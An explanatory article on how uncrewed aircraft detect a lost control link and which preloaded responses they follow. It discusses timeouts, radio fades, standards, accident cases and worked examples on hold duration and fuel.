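# Lost-link procedures in uncrewed aircraft: what the aircraft does when its operator cannot reach it

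## What a lost link is and what the aircraft must do without its operator

The operator of an uncrewed aircraft, meaning the crew or organisation that commands it, works from a ground control station. A radio or satellite connection, called the control link, carries commands to the aircraft and sends back its position and condition. If this link fails for longer than a set time, the aircraft enters a state called lost link. It then follows its lost-link procedure, a set of preloaded instructions to circle, fly home, continue along its route, land or end the flight immediately.

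Uncrewed aircraft range from small hobby drones to large military surveillance aircraft. In the NASA study *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues name regional air cargo as a likely early commercial use of the large ones, which would fly between ordinary airports among ordinary traffic. They consider loss of the control link a key barrier to this use.

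### The parts of the system

The aircraft carries an autopilot, a computer that reads the sensors and works the motors and control surfaces. The more of the flying the operator has left to the autopilot, the less a broken link matters in the first seconds. A large aircraft on a programmed route can stay on it without input from the ground. A broken link matters more for a small drone under direct stick control. If the drone runs the open-source autopilot PX4, it keeps flying the last known stick position until a timeout expires, according to the *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* section of the PX4 manual.

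The ground equipment consists of the ground control station's consoles and radios. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) also lists cloud services.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, treats the control link as a logical connection, whatever equipment carries it. That wording appears in the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Aeronautical Telecommunications, Vol VI* (2025), a consultation draft that transposes ICAO's standard directly and is due to apply from 26 November 2026. At a minimum, the link consists of an uplink, which carries commands from a transmitter on the ground to a receiver in the aircraft, and a downlink, which carries status from a transmitter in the aircraft to a receiver on the ground. Either may run by line of sight to or from a ground antenna or through a satellite,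 and several companies may each supply part of the link. A document from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, describes components working in series or in parallel and attributes long interruptions to radio propagation and interference.

### Four failures that look alike from the ground

If only the uplink fails, commands no longer reach the aircraft, but the operator can still monitor its height and heading and see when the stored procedure begins. The aircraft can detect this failure itself because messages stop arriving.

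Losing only the downlink is worse. The aircraft still receives and follows commands, but the crew's displays freeze or go blank. The aircraft cannot directly detect that its transmissions aren't being received, so the lost-link procedure may not start unless the ground equipment reports the fault over the uplink or stops transmitting. Air Force Times' *Signal loss and confusion over presence of instructor pilot* describes how a US Air Force crew flying a Predator, an armed surveillance aircraft, regained the uplink after a software fault and lost the downlink about five seconds later. They could control the aircraft but had no signal to show it. The aircraft crashed, and the loss, including its munitions, came to $4.2 million. Another Predator lost its downlink in May 2009 and never returned. Searchers found no crash site, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator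 accident report* (2009). A crew that loses only the downlink can easily assume that the stored procedure has taken over and stop flying an aircraft they still control.

American usage covers both cases with one term. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) notice to its controllers, defines a lost link as a fault in either path. The FAA glossary entry reproduced in PilotsCafe's *Lost Link (LL)* also counts an interruption as a lost link. ICAO's text distinguishes the two by how long they last, and it requires distinct alerts to the pilot when transmission stops and when reception stops. ICAO's distinctions are more useful for writing procedures, since the right action depends on which half of the link still works. Sakakeeny and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that the link fails completely and never recovers. That is reasonable in a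 traffic simulation, but it leaves out cases like the Predator crash, in which half the link still worked.

Loss of voice contact with air traffic control is, in principle, a separate failure from loss of the control link. In a crewed aircraft, it leaves a pilot who is still in control but cannot talk to controllers. Controllers take 7600, the standard transponder code for radio failure, to mean this, and Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400* gives that as the reason uncrewed aircraft need their own code. The two failures overlap because designers expect the operator of a large uncrewed aircraft to speak to controllers through a radio on the aircraft, with the control link as the relay. Losing the link therefore also cuts off voice contact, unless the operator has a telephone line or some other path to the controller. The relay can also fail by itself, in which case the operator still flies the aircraft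 and has only a radio failure to deal with.

An aircraft that loses satellite navigation loses its position but stays in contact with its operator. The PX4 autopilot has separate triggers for losing the handheld controller, the ground station's data link and the position estimate. Most responses to a lost link need a position, and PX4's return mode requires both a valid global position and a known home point. If the position estimate fails while no pilot has manual control, PX4 tries to return if it can. Otherwise it tries to land, which needs a local position estimate, and if it cannot land it descends. Losing both the link and the position can therefore rule out the response chosen for a lost link. *UAS Loss of Link (UL2) Standardization* (Dean, Lubkowski and colleagues, 2012), a graduate project for the research organisation MITRE, excludes this case by assuming that everything except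 the control link works. Any procedure whose only response is to fly home makes the same assumption.

### One loss, minute by minute

In this invented example, a cargo aircraft is cruising toward Fort Worth Alliance airport in Texas at 240 knots, or four nautical miles a minute. It is flying under instrument flight rules (IFR) on a route that a controller has cleared. The stages of the example come from a breakdown by the firm Cavan Solutions that Sakakeeny and colleagues use, and the timings come from published proposals.

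- 10:00. The last good message arrives. Nothing aboard changes, and the autopilot stays on the cleared route. An alert sounds at the ground control station, and the crew works on the link and tries to call the controller. In the draft timeline by Dean and colleagues, too, the pilot recognises the loss before the aircraft does.
- 10:04. The aircraft declares the link lost. A working paper before ICAO's panel in 2020 proposed this wait of 240 seconds for en route airspace, and 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport. The aircraft has covered 16 miles since the last message. Its transponder switches to code 7400, and it begins a first segment, which is generally more of the same route. The segment gives controllers time to move other traffic.
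- 10:06. The controller should know by now. A study from the FAA's technical center suggests telling controllers within two minutes, and allowing no turn for at least four minutes after they have the aircraft's lost-link route.
- 10:10. If the controller received the route at 10:06, this is the earliest moment for a turn. The second segment begins.

What happens in the second segment is the substance of the procedure. The author has five basic responses to choose from and can chain them:

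- Hold: circle or hover at a set place and altitude.
- Return: fly back to the take-off point or another stored location.
- Continue: fly the planned route to the destination.
- Land: come down at once, at or near the present position.
- Terminate: end the flight deliberately, by cutting the engine, opening a parachute or crashing in a chosen place.

Under ICAO's text, when the link returns, the pilot must take a deliberate action before normal flight can resume. The pilot and controller then agree on how the aircraft will rejoin its flight plan, or on another route, and the lost-link event ends only after they have agreed.

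The link may also never come back. RTCA, a US standards body, published guidance for this case in 2023 as DO-400. As Sakakeeny and colleagues paraphrase it, an arriving aircraft flies to the limit of its last clearance and, if it is already on a published arrival route, finishes that route. It then proceeds to the start of the approach named in its flight plan, flies that approach and lands. Meanwhile, controllers direct other traffic around the aircraft because they cannot redirect it.

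Landing is a weak point because a pilot on an ordinary instrument approach must see the runway by a set height or break off, and an uncrewed aircraft has nobody aboard to see it. Sakakeeny and colleagues therefore assume the strictest category of instrument landing system, the only one that permits a landing with no visibility. They add that no landing system was certified for routine uncrewed use when they wrote.

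### The rule for a pilot whose radio has failed

Crewed aviation settled a similar problem long ago. A pilot in cloud with a dead radio cannot receive instructions, and the controller still has to keep other aircraft out of the way. In the US, section 91.185 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers this situation. The section was last amended in October 1989, according to the 9 June 2026 version of *IFR operations* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition.

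A pilot who is in visual conditions, or who comes into them later, stays in them and lands as soon as practicable. Otherwise the pilot takes the first of these routes that exists:

1. the route in the last clearance received;
2. for a pilot whom the controller was steering by headings ("radar vectors"), the direct line to the fix, route or airway that the controller named;
3. the route that the controller said to expect;
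4. the route in the filed flight plan.

The rule requires the pilot to fly each segment of the route at the highest of three altitudes: the last one assigned, the minimum for instrument flight on that segment, and any that the controller said to expect. If a controller has assigned 7,000 feet and mentioned no other altitude, the pilot flies at 9,000 feet on a segment where the minimum is 9,000, then returns to 7,000 on a later segment where the minimum is 5,000. If the clearance ends at a point where an approach begins, the pilot starts descending as close as possible to the time the controller gave for further clearance or, if the controller gave none, to the estimated time of arrival.

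These procedures work without restoring communication because the pilot and controller know the same rule and the same clearance, so the controller can predict what the pilot will do next. *Two-way Radio Communications Failure*, a section of the FAA's manual for pilots, states that controllers will act on the assumption that the pilot is following 91.185.

The ICAO working paper of 2020 based its lost-link procedures on the radio-failure rules for this reason, and Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS* reports the same aim for DO-400, which becomes official guidance only if the FAA adopts it. Lost-link procedures have not been uniform. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* (2012) describes manufacturers and operators each using their own, which makes the aircraft less predictable. Under the FAA's standing instructions to its facilities,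 in *14 CFR Part 91, UAS Operations*, procedures still vary by type of aircraft, and each operator's authorisation contains the details. A controller therefore has to find the right document when an uncrewed aircraft loses its link, whereas one rule covers any airliner that loses radio contact.

The precedent applies only in part. Its first branch, to stay in visual conditions and land, assumes that someone aboard can see outside. Radar vectors are also a problem. Around busy airports such as those of Dallas and Fort Worth, published arrival routes often end before the approach begins, and controllers direct aircraft across the gap by voice. DO-400 has to replace those directions with a fixed instruction to proceed to the start of the approach.

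Automatic collision avoidance may also take the aircraft off its predicted path. Writing for the international federation of controllers' associations, Diotalevi (2026) reports in *Report of the IFATCA Representative* that ICAO plans wording to tell military pilots that an aircraft they intercept may manoeuvre by itself even with its link lost.

The largest difference is that a competent pilot on board can handle whatever the rule omits, which is why section 91.185 can be short. The FAA concedes in its manual that it is virtually impossible to write regulations for every possible radio failure. It expects pilots to use good judgment in situations the rule doesn't cover, and another regulation lets them break the rule in an emergency. If a lost-link procedure omits a situation, the aircraft has only whatever default its software contains.

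### An order that nobody can correct

A lost-link procedure is a set of instructions written before the link fails, by someone who will be unable to correct them afterward. What the operator and those the operator answers to want from a flight depends on circumstances such as the weather at the destination, who is on the ground below, and how much the cargo matters that day. While the link works, the operator can adjust to these circumstances. Once it fails, only the wishes that the author wrote into the procedure affect the flight. How much of what these people want can the author specify in advance?

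The order needs at least a trigger, an action, limits and an end. The trigger is the condition that puts the order into effect, which the aircraft must be able to measure. The action is one of the five responses or a sequence of them. The limits are the places, altitudes and fuel states that the aircraft must respect while it acts. The end specifies how control passes back if the link returns, and where and how the flight finishes if it does not.

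Under the FAA's 2016 notice, a lost-link procedure should include, at a minimum, a route, orbit points, altitudes, a communications procedure and preplanned termination points. Of the elements listed above, these supply an action, some of the limits and one of the endings, but no trigger and no time for leaving an orbit. The termination points are for use if recovery of the aircraft "is deemed unfeasible", but the notice doesn't specify who decides this. The operator may well reach that judgment but can't send it to the aircraft without a link. Whoever writes the procedure therefore has to replace that judgment in advance with a condition the autopilot can test, such as the number of minutes in the hold or the amount of fuel remaining.

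The responses set for separate failures also have to work together. PX4 lets its user set one response for losing contact with the handheld controller and another for losing contact with the ground station, and if both links fail at once, it carries out the more severe response. If one response is to return and the other is to land, the drone lands where it is, even if it is over water and the user never considered that both links might fail there.

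## Deciding that the link is lost

An aircraft can't measure whether its operator can still reach it, only how long ago the last message arrived, so it has to trigger its lost-link procedure after a period of silence. A gap in commands alone doesn't reliably indicate a lost link, because an operator watching an aircraft fly a programmed route may have nothing to send for minutes. Both ends therefore send a heartbeat, a short message at a fixed rate whose only purpose is to show that the link works. The receiver restarts a timer with each heartbeat and declares the link lost if the timer reaches a set value, the timeout. Counting missed heartbeats is equivalent, since three misses at one heartbeat a second are about three seconds of silence.

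ICAO's *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), the standard behind the Fijian draft, puts a waiting period between a working link and a lost one. An interruption moves the system from its nominal state into a "decision state". If the interruption outlasts the "lost C2 link decision time", the system enters the lost state. A link counts as interrupted if it goes silent or if its messages arrive too late or corrupted.

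A simple heartbeat timer can't detect a delayed link. Honeywell's *Final Test Report* (2023) describes flights for the FAA in which a drone carried satellite, cellular and C-band radios (C-band here is a microwave link to a ground antenna). Before one flight, the C-band link was delayed by about seven seconds. Heartbeats sent once a second over such a link can still arrive once a second, so the timer never runs out even though each heartbeat is seven seconds old. Honeywell's software instead measured the heartbeats' round-trip time, so it could detect delays as well as missing heartbeats.

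### How many misses to wait for

A short timeout sets off the procedure during breaks that would have ended by themselves. A long one leaves the aircraft flying without commands when the link really has gone. A made-up link shows the size of the trade. It carries one heartbeat a second, each lost independently with probability p, and the procedure starts after n misses in a row. Every false alarm begins with a heartbeat that arrives (probability 1−p) followed by n that don't (probability pⁿ), so in N heartbeats the expected number of false alarms is about

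$$N(1-p)p^n$$

For an hour of flight, N is 3,600. With p = 0.1, waiting for three misses gives about 3.2 false alarms, and waiting for five gives about 0.03, or one in roughly 31 hours. At 60 metres per second, the two extra seconds add 120 metres of uncommanded flight. On these numbers, waiting longer is worthwhile, since each further miss adds only 60 metres and cuts the false alarms by a factor of ten.

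Whether 120 metres is acceptable depends on what the aircraft is doing. A small drone under stick control could cross a property line in that distance. A cargo aircraft on a cleared route is still doing what the controller expects, but a false alarm makes controllers move other traffic. This helps to explain why the 2020 proposal to ICAO's panel could allow a much longer wait en route than near an airport.

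### Fades come in bursts

The formula assumes that misses are independent, which isn't true of radio links. *Control and Non-Payload Communications Generation 7 Radio Flight Test Report* (Shalkhauser, Ishac and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of a prototype control-link radio on a NASA jet over plains, hills and Lake Erie. Much of the loss came from reflections. A signal that bounces off the ground or water can cancel the direct signal, and the loss continues until the aircraft's position relative to the station changes enough to end it. On one outbound climb over hills, messages to the aircraft dropped out briefly about 35 nautical miles from the station. A steeper climb lost fewer messages. Over the lake, at 60 miles, the aircraft had clear contact at 12,000 feet but lost messages at 15,500.

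They also measured how long fades lasted, counting as a fade any stretch in which the signal fell below its predicted strength by more than a chosen margin, in decibels. Over flat ground at 15 miles, with the aircraft one degree above the horizon and a margin of 3 decibels, the signal was in a fade 9.5% of the time, close to the p = 0.1 of the made-up link. There were 6.4 fades a minute, averaging one second each. The NASA team's data-rate analysis assumed 20 messages a second for departure and arrival. At that rate, a one-second fade wipes out 20 messages in a row, which would have a probability of 10⁻²⁰ if losses were independent. Sending heartbeats faster therefore doesn't justify a proportionally shorter timeout. The author has to set the timeout in seconds, based on how long fades last.

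At one heartbeat a second, those particular fades do look roughly independent, because most of them cost about one beat. The approximation gets worse as the link gets better. At 45 miles, raising the margin from 6 to 9 decibels cut the fades from 1.2 to 0.4 a minute, but their average length rose from 0.6 to 1.5 seconds. The extra margin had removed the short fades and left the long ones, which are the ones that run out a timeout. (Some measurements at that range are missing, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

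Suppose the made-up link still loses one heartbeat in ten, but each miss now has a probability q = 0.5 of being followed by another, so a run of misses lasts two beats on average. The expected number of false alarms becomes Np(1−q)qⁿ⁻¹, which reduces to the earlier formula when q equals p.

| Misses before the procedure starts | Distance flown meanwhile at 60 m/s | False alarms per hour, independent misses | False alarms per hour, clustered misses |
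|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 180 m | 3.2 | 45 |
| 4 | 240 m | 0.32 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 300 m | 0.03 | 11 |
| 10 | 600 m | below 0.000001 | 0.35 |

Each extra miss now only halves the number of false alarms, so it takes ten misses to reduce them to about one every three hours, compared with four on the link with independent losses. Both links have the same average loss rate, so measuring only that rate won't reveal the difference.

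### Three seconds, five seconds, three strikes

A timeout settles when the link is lost. The procedure also needs a rule for when the link is back, and for what to do if it keeps failing. Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *DesCert*, wrote out such a procedure in full for ArduCopter, an open-source autopilot for drones with rotors. Their project developed tools for certifying software, so its time limits are inputs to a case study and not findings about radio. In their description it runs like this:

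1. If no heartbeat arrives for three seconds, the drone flies to a rally point, a stored place for emergency hovering.
2. It hovers there and tries for five seconds to re-establish the connection "without loss".
3. If that fails, it returns to its launch point and the mission ends.
4. If it succeeds, the drone resumes the mission, and a strike counter goes up by one.
5. Once the counter reaches three, the drone returns to launch, on the ground that the link is unreliable.

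The test for restoring the link requires more than the arrival of one heartbeat. If one were enough, a link on the edge of failure could switch the drone back and forth between mission and emergency every few seconds. But a strict test can also reject a link that delivers most of its messages. If "without loss" means that five heartbeats in a row must arrive, the made-up link, which delivers 90% of its messages with independent misses, passes only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A drone allowed only one attempt would then go home about four times in ten.

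The counter tracks earlier losses to deal with a loop that the first four steps can create. The mission plan assumes that rally points are within radio range of the ground station. Suppose the route passes behind a hill that blocks the signal. The drone loses the link there, flies to a rally point with good reception, has a clean link for five seconds and returns to the route, where the same hill blocks the signal again. Each recovery follows the rules, but nothing in those four steps would stop the cycle before the battery ran low.

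The count of link losses is crude because the description includes no way for it to go down. Three brief fades spread over a long flight end the mission, just as three losses behind the same hill do. At 3.2 false alarms an hour, an ordinary lossy link would bring the count to three in a little under an hour on average, even if nothing else were wrong.

Shankar and colleagues then rewrote the procedure in a formal requirements language, but the two versions differ. In the prose version, the drone goes home when the third recovery brings the counter to three. In the formal version, the drone checks the counter when a new loss begins and goes to the rally point if the count is below three. If each loss adds one after that check, the drone goes to the rally point after each of the first three losses, and only the fourth ends the mission. Programmers working from different versions could therefore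 build drones that behave differently on the same flight, and an operator could not tell which behaviour to expect.

The formal version also had to rank six emergencies. Loss of the control link comes last, behind a low battery, loss of satellite navigation and three kinds of boundary violation. The drone starts the steps above only from normal flight, when none of the other five emergencies is in progress.

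### Why the two ends disagree

The aircraft's timer tracks the uplink and the ground station's tracks the downlink, and either path can fail while the other still works. Shalkhauser and colleagues often found heavier losses from ground to air than from air to ground, because the reflections differ in the two directions. During the trouble at 15,500 feet over Lake Erie, the downlink messages were unaffected. In that situation, the crew still sees current data even though the aircraft may be about to declare the link lost.

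If the aircraft's downlink includes the time since it last received a signal from the ground, the crew can follow the aircraft's lost-link timer. But exchanging acknowledgements can't remove all uncertainty, because whoever sends the last one can't know whether it arrived.

The disagreement gets worse when the control link consists of several radios and both ends have to agree on which one is in use. On its first flight, Honeywell simulated four lost links by blocking the uplink for about three to eight seconds, with no other radio available, while data from the aircraft could still reach the ground. The test team flew the drone over a separate link, so the cuts did not affect their control of it. Each time, the system stayed offline for about 35 seconds, mostly because it had to re-establish the connection after the radio path reopened. A fifth cut, with the satellite radio available as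 a backup, still took nearly 24 seconds to repair. Anyone who sets a timeout from the length of radio fades alone would badly underestimate how long this system stays offline.

After a similar cut on the second flight, the drone's software reported C-band as the active link, while the ground station reported cellular. C-band was down throughout that flight. Honeywell attributed a similar mismatch on the first flight to a display that lagged by a few seconds. Such a lag is harmless if everyone knows about it.

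An earlier version of the software had a more serious fault. If the two ends briefly had different information about which radios were available, each could select a different radio and try no other. They could then keep trying to connect indefinitely, even though a usable link existed. Honeywell's engineers changed the software so that both ends try every radio, including those that appear to be down, until one connects. They still concluded that keeping the two ends in agreement is hard to do reliably when faults occur. They suggested a design with no single active link, in which each end sends and listens on whatever radios it has, so the two ends don't have to agree on one. The aircraft must still determine by itself when contact has been lost on all of them, whether because of a hill, a software fault or jamming.

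### How standards specify a link

Choosing a timeout requires knowing how often the link will drop out and for how long. The usual measure is availability, the share of the planned time in which the link works. Ertürk, Hosseini and colleagues (2020), in *Requirements and Technologies Towards UAM*, a paper on air taxis and city cargo flights, put the typical requirement for control links at 99.999% or more, which allows at most 0.036 seconds of outage per hour of flight. They also warn that buildings can weaken a signal by several tens of decibels, enough to cut it off, so they expect these aircraft to need more than one link.

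A link's availability doesn't determine how often a timeout expires. A link with 99.9% availability is down for 3.6 seconds in an hour. A single 3.6-second outage would trigger a three-second timeout, but 36 separate gaps of a tenth of a second would not. Continuity is a more relevant measure. An ICAO working paper defines it as the probability that a system performs its function without unscheduled interruptions during the intended period of operation. Its value still depends on how long a gap must be to count as an interruption.

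The terms also differ between documents. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) notes in *CS ACNS.B.DLS.B1.030 Integrity*, part of its rules for text messages between pilots and controllers, that its term "continuity" corresponds to "availability" in a related industry standard. Anyone comparing two suppliers' percentages should check the definitions first.

According to Honeywell, RTCA's standard for control links, DO-377A, requires messages to get through in one direction within 1.0 second at least 95% of the time. The standard also sets a transaction expiration time, the longest that an exchange over the link may take before it materially affects safety in the airspace. This is three seconds on the surface and during departure and arrival, and five seconds in cruise in most controlled and uncontrolled airspace. The timeout for declaring a lost link is a separate limit that covers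 the state of the whole flight and can be far longer.

Honeywell tested the limit by ordering its system to switch from one radio to another 65 times, and the switch finished in time in 51 cases. Latency was within the limit on every cellular test and on 16 of 19 satellite tests, but latency is measured only for messages that arrive. On the eighth flight, 99.7% of the C-band latency measurements were under one second, but only 71% of the messages sent during the flight arrived. Deliberate cuts during that flight explain part of the loss, though Honeywell found C-band less reliable than the other two links even after repairs.

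RTCA's DO-377B, which replaced DO-377A in December 2023, doesn't apply to flights under Part 107, the US rule for small commercial drones, according to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Minimum Aviation System Performance Standards for C2 Link Systems* (2023). Operators of these flights have to find their own figures for the link, and the figures depend heavily on where they fly. To reach 99.9% availability at 15 miles and a low angle, Shalkhauser and colleagues needed a margin of 5.5 decibels over flat ground and 19.4 over open water, which is about 25 times as much signal power. A timeout that rarely gives a false alarm over farmland may therefore give many over a lake.

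## Choosing the response and planning its route

When the timeout expires, the aircraft begins the response that its procedure's author chose, possibly months earlier. To choose one, the author has to know which outcomes matter most. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4—Operations Procedures* (2026), the US Air Force manual for the Global Hawk, a large surveillance aircraft, ranks the priorities for people who approve mission plans. They should first consider how predictable the flight path is, in order to minimise loss of life, and then minimise damage to equipment and property; the ranking doesn't include mission success.

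### Two written procedures

The RQ-7B Shadow is a small fixed-wing surveillance aircraft of the US military. Its lost-link procedure appears in *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, a filing from 2010 or later for a flight authorisation:

1. The aircraft waits through 15 seconds of silence.
2. It flies straight to a stored place called the Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point, at 2,000 feet above the ground or at its assigned altitude if that is lower.
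3. It circles there for up to an hour.
4. If the link hasn't returned by then, it stops its engine and opens a parachute.

The altitude in step 2 matches the limits of the parachute system, which doesn't work below 500 feet or above 2,000. The aircraft must also stay inside the airspace assigned to the flight. Since it flies to the holding point in a straight line, that point must be reachable from anywhere in the airspace without crossing the boundary. In an L-shaped area, only points in the corner of the L qualify.

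Under the filing, the Shadow doesn't try to land on a runway by itself after losing its link. If only voice communications fail, the operator can still command the aircraft and sends it to the same holding point. If voice isn't restored, the operator directs it to the normal recovery point and lands it on the runway.

The Skydio X10, a small drone with four rotors, returns home instead. When it loses the link, it starts a timer and continues any automated task it was doing, or stops and hovers if the pilot was flying it by hand. When the timer runs out, it flies home and lands (Skydio, 2024). According to Skydio's current instructions, the operator can set the timer to between 10 and 180 seconds, with a default of 10. On arrival, the drone hovers for another 30 seconds by default before it lands.

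Much of the difference between the two comes from what each aircraft needs to land. The X10 can land on a small flat patch, so returning home is easy and usually safe. The Shadow needs a prepared recovery site, and the filing allows for some damage to the aircraft so that the place where it comes down is known.

### Holding and continuing

Holding suits a link loss that is expected to be short, in a place where the aircraft can stay without endangering anyone. It assumes that the operator will want to resume the flight and that the aircraft can stay where it is, which strong wind can prevent. In January 2018 a SkyRanger R60 drone over Brixton, London, met winds above its manufacturer's limit and could not hold its position. According to the AAIB, Britain's air accident investigators, it then tried to return and land automatically, but a software error made it start landing away from its home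 point. It lost its link on the way down, probably because it had drifted behind a five-storey building, and hit a tree.

A hold also has to end, and the procedure's author may not have deliberately chosen how. An X10 operator who selects "Hover" can have the drone land after a set time, using its cameras to find a safe spot nearby. Otherwise, the drone hovers until its battery runs low and then flies to its home or launch point. If it is too dark for the cameras, it descends vertically and lands.

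Continuing is the natural choice for a cargo aircraft on a cleared route, because controllers already expect it to fly that route. It may also be the quickest way to land. Ninety minutes into a two-hour flight without wind, the destination is half an hour away, while home is an hour and a half away. A survey drone that loses its link behind a hill may regain radio contact by continuing along its route.

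The danger of continuing is that the plan may no longer be what the operator wants. If a runway closes or rescue helicopters arrive in the survey area after the link fails, the aircraft flies on as before. Continuing an armed mission is worse, because nobody can call off the attack. The X10 continues its task only until the timer runs out, so at 10 metres per second it covers 100 metres under the default setting and 1.8 kilometres under the longest.

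### Returning

Returning to a stored place assumes that the operator wants the aircraft there, the way is clear, and the aircraft has enough energy to reach it. Small drones often return by default because the operator is usually standing near the launch point. However, "home" isn't always the launch point. In the 2024 procedure, the X10 lands at its preset home point if it has one. Otherwise it goes to the last place where it tracked a subject, or to the take-off point if it tracked none. A drone that has been following a car could therefore land on a road. Skydio's current return settings list only the home point and the launch point as fallbacks after a hover, so an operator should check what the installed software does.

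Wind can make a return impossible. A drone with a top speed of 10 metres per second, flying towards home into a 12 metre-per-second wind, is blown away from home at 2 metres per second while its battery drains. Something similar happened to a police drone over Poole, England, according to the *AAIB-27040 accident report extract* from CHIRP, a British programme for confidential incident reports. One of the drone's two batteries had disconnected after take-off, which limited its speed to less than that of the wind at 400 feet. The drone drifted out of sight and lost communication. When the battery ran low, it began an automatic landing, hit the wall of a house and came to rest on a balcony.

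The aircraft also has to keep working for the whole trip. ATSB's *Collision with terrain involving Lockheed Martin Stalker XE VTOL UAS* covers an Australian accident in October 2016. Two seconds after the link broke, the software commanded the aircraft to keep its current altitude command, fly to the launch point, descend and land. A battery connector failed 11 minutes into the flight, and the aircraft lost all electrical power before it could complete these steps.

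### Landing and terminating

Landing at once is right when a failing battery or position estimate means the aircraft probably can't reach anywhere better. This relies on the ground below being clear, but in Poole there was a house below. When its battery is low, the X10 tries to reduce this risk by looking for the flattest clear surface within reach. If it loses its link after both satellite and visual navigation have failed, it descends where it is, but it may drift because it can't hold its position.

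People nearby also need to know what an automatic landing looks like. In October 2024, a Holybro X500 drone in Cambridgeshire began a low-voltage emergency landing as its pilot was landing it by hand. According to the AAIB, this procedure starts with a climb to 15 metres. The pilot saw a climb he hadn't commanded and cut the motors, and the drone fell about six metres.

Termination makes sense when the aircraft is about to leave its permitted area or run out of fuel, and when further flight is more dangerous than a crash at a place chosen beforehand. Global Hawk planners load ditch points and also termination points, where the aircraft is meant to hit the ground. Inside territorial waters, they may load only points that the responsible authority has approved.

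If the aircraft will come down under a parachute, the planner has to allow for wind drift as well as choose a landing point. An aircraft that opens its parachute at 2,000 feet and sinks at 20 feet per second takes 100 seconds to land, and a 20-knot wind carries it about a kilometre in that time. The planner therefore needs an empty area of at least that radius, or a reliable wind forecast. A written termination procedure also doesn't guarantee that the flight will end as planned. An Army Shadow that lost contact in January 2017 apparently flew on until its fuel ran out, according to StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2017).

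The X10 also has a termination command, but the pilot gives it by holding down two buttons on the controller for three seconds, so it doesn't work once the link is lost.

### How long to wait before the next stage

Each stage of a chained procedure needs an end condition. The delivery company DroneUp wrote one such procedure for drones that lower parcels on a winch. A drone that loses its connection to the company's server waits 45 seconds and then secures the winch. If the winch still hasn't locked 105 seconds after the loss, the drone lets the line out, presumably to free it if it has caught on something, and flies home. If the fault is between the autopilot and the drone's onboard computer, the drone waits only five seconds before flying back along its planned mission path.

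The right stages also depend on where the aircraft is in its flight. Holding or flying home makes no sense for an aircraft already rolling along the runway. When an MQ-9, a large armed aircraft, lost its uplink three seconds after touching down, it entered a separate routine for that situation, which the U.S. Air Force calls "high speed lost link logic".

The length of a wait is a decision under uncertainty, and an illustration with invented numbers shows its structure. An aircraft is holding, and its next stage is to abandon the mission and go home. Let h be the chance that the link recovers in the next minute, V the value of saving the mission, and c the cost of waiting that minute, in fuel, risk and airspace that others can't use. Waiting another minute pays if

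$$hV > c$$

With V = 100 and c = 2, the aircraft should leave when h falls below 0.02.

If h never changes, this rule gives the same answer every minute. The aircraft should wait until fuel forces it to leave if h stays at 0.05, and leave immediately if h stays at 0.01. A fixed wait of, say, ten minutes is justified only if there is reason to think recovery becomes less likely as the silence goes on.

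The aircraft's response usually depends on how long the link has been lost, because some causes are temporary and others are not. The longer the silence, the more likely the cause is to last. Interference from a signal reflecting off a lake ends in seconds. An X10 controller shuts itself down when it reaches 50°C, and the drone can't distinguish this from any other lost connection. The US Department of the Interior's safety bulletin *Handheld Radio Interference* (2026) warns that a handheld radio within 12 inches of that controller can disable it temporarily or permanently, which sends the drone home.

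To put numbers on this, suppose that four losses in five are passing ones, each with a 0.3 chance of ending in any given minute, and that the rest are permanent. After t minutes of silence, the chance of recovery in the next minute is

$$h_t = 0.3 \times \frac{0.8 \times 0.7^t}{0.8 \times 0.7^t + 0.2}$$

The fraction is the probability that the loss is a passing one, given that it has already lasted t minutes.

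| Minutes of silence | Chance that the loss is a passing one | Chance of recovery in the next minute (h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 11 | 0.07 | 0.022 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.016 |

The aircraft should leave after 12 minutes. Making the mission ten times as valuable lowers the threshold to 0.002, but the wait grows only to 18 minutes because h is falling fast by then. The speed of recovery matters more. If passing losses have only a 0.1 chance of ending each minute, the original mission justifies a wait of 27 minutes. This helps whoever writes the procedure, because they can estimate recovery times from records of past outages but can only guess at what a future mission will be worth.

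V must be the value lost by leaving the hold. If the operator can regain the link on the way home and turn the aircraft round, that loss is less than the whole mission. DroneUp's procedure makes this harder because the return continues even after the connection comes back. The pilot has to pause it, and the next step in the checklist is to select a return again. For the Shadow, leaving the hold means stopping the engine, so V includes possible damage to the aircraft, and a long wait is easier to justify. For the X10, it often means only having to launch again. The ten-second default is still short for some equipment. Honeywell's test system needed about 35 seconds to reconnect after each brief cut, so its drone would have gone home every time under that default.

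The rule also accounts for only the next minute. If the crew is restarting a ground station and needs 20 minutes, h is close to zero now and high later, so an aircraft following the rule leaves too soon. Such repairs could justify an hour's hold better than radio fades can. A procedure author who expects them should compare the total downside of waiting with the chance of recovery by the end of the repair.

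### The fuel limit

An aircraft that is meant to go home must leave while it has enough fuel to get there, however likely the link is to recover. In another invented example, the link fails when the aircraft is two hours from home, with 300 kg of fuel aboard and a burn rate of 60 kg an hour.

- Flight home: 120 kg, plus 10% for wind, makes 132 kg.
- Reserve for 45 minutes: 45 kg.
- Left for holding: 300 − 132 − 45 = 123 kg, or about 2 hours 3 minutes.

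This is the longest hold that the fuel allows. On the numbers in the table, the aircraft would have left long before.

The wind allowance is small. At 120 knots, a headwind of only 11 knots adds 10% to the flight home. A 30-knot headwind lengthens the flight to 2 hours 40 minutes, and the aircraft arrives with 17 minutes of its reserve left. An author who knows the forecast should base the allowance on it, but a procedure written for a whole season has to assume a stronger headwind than average.

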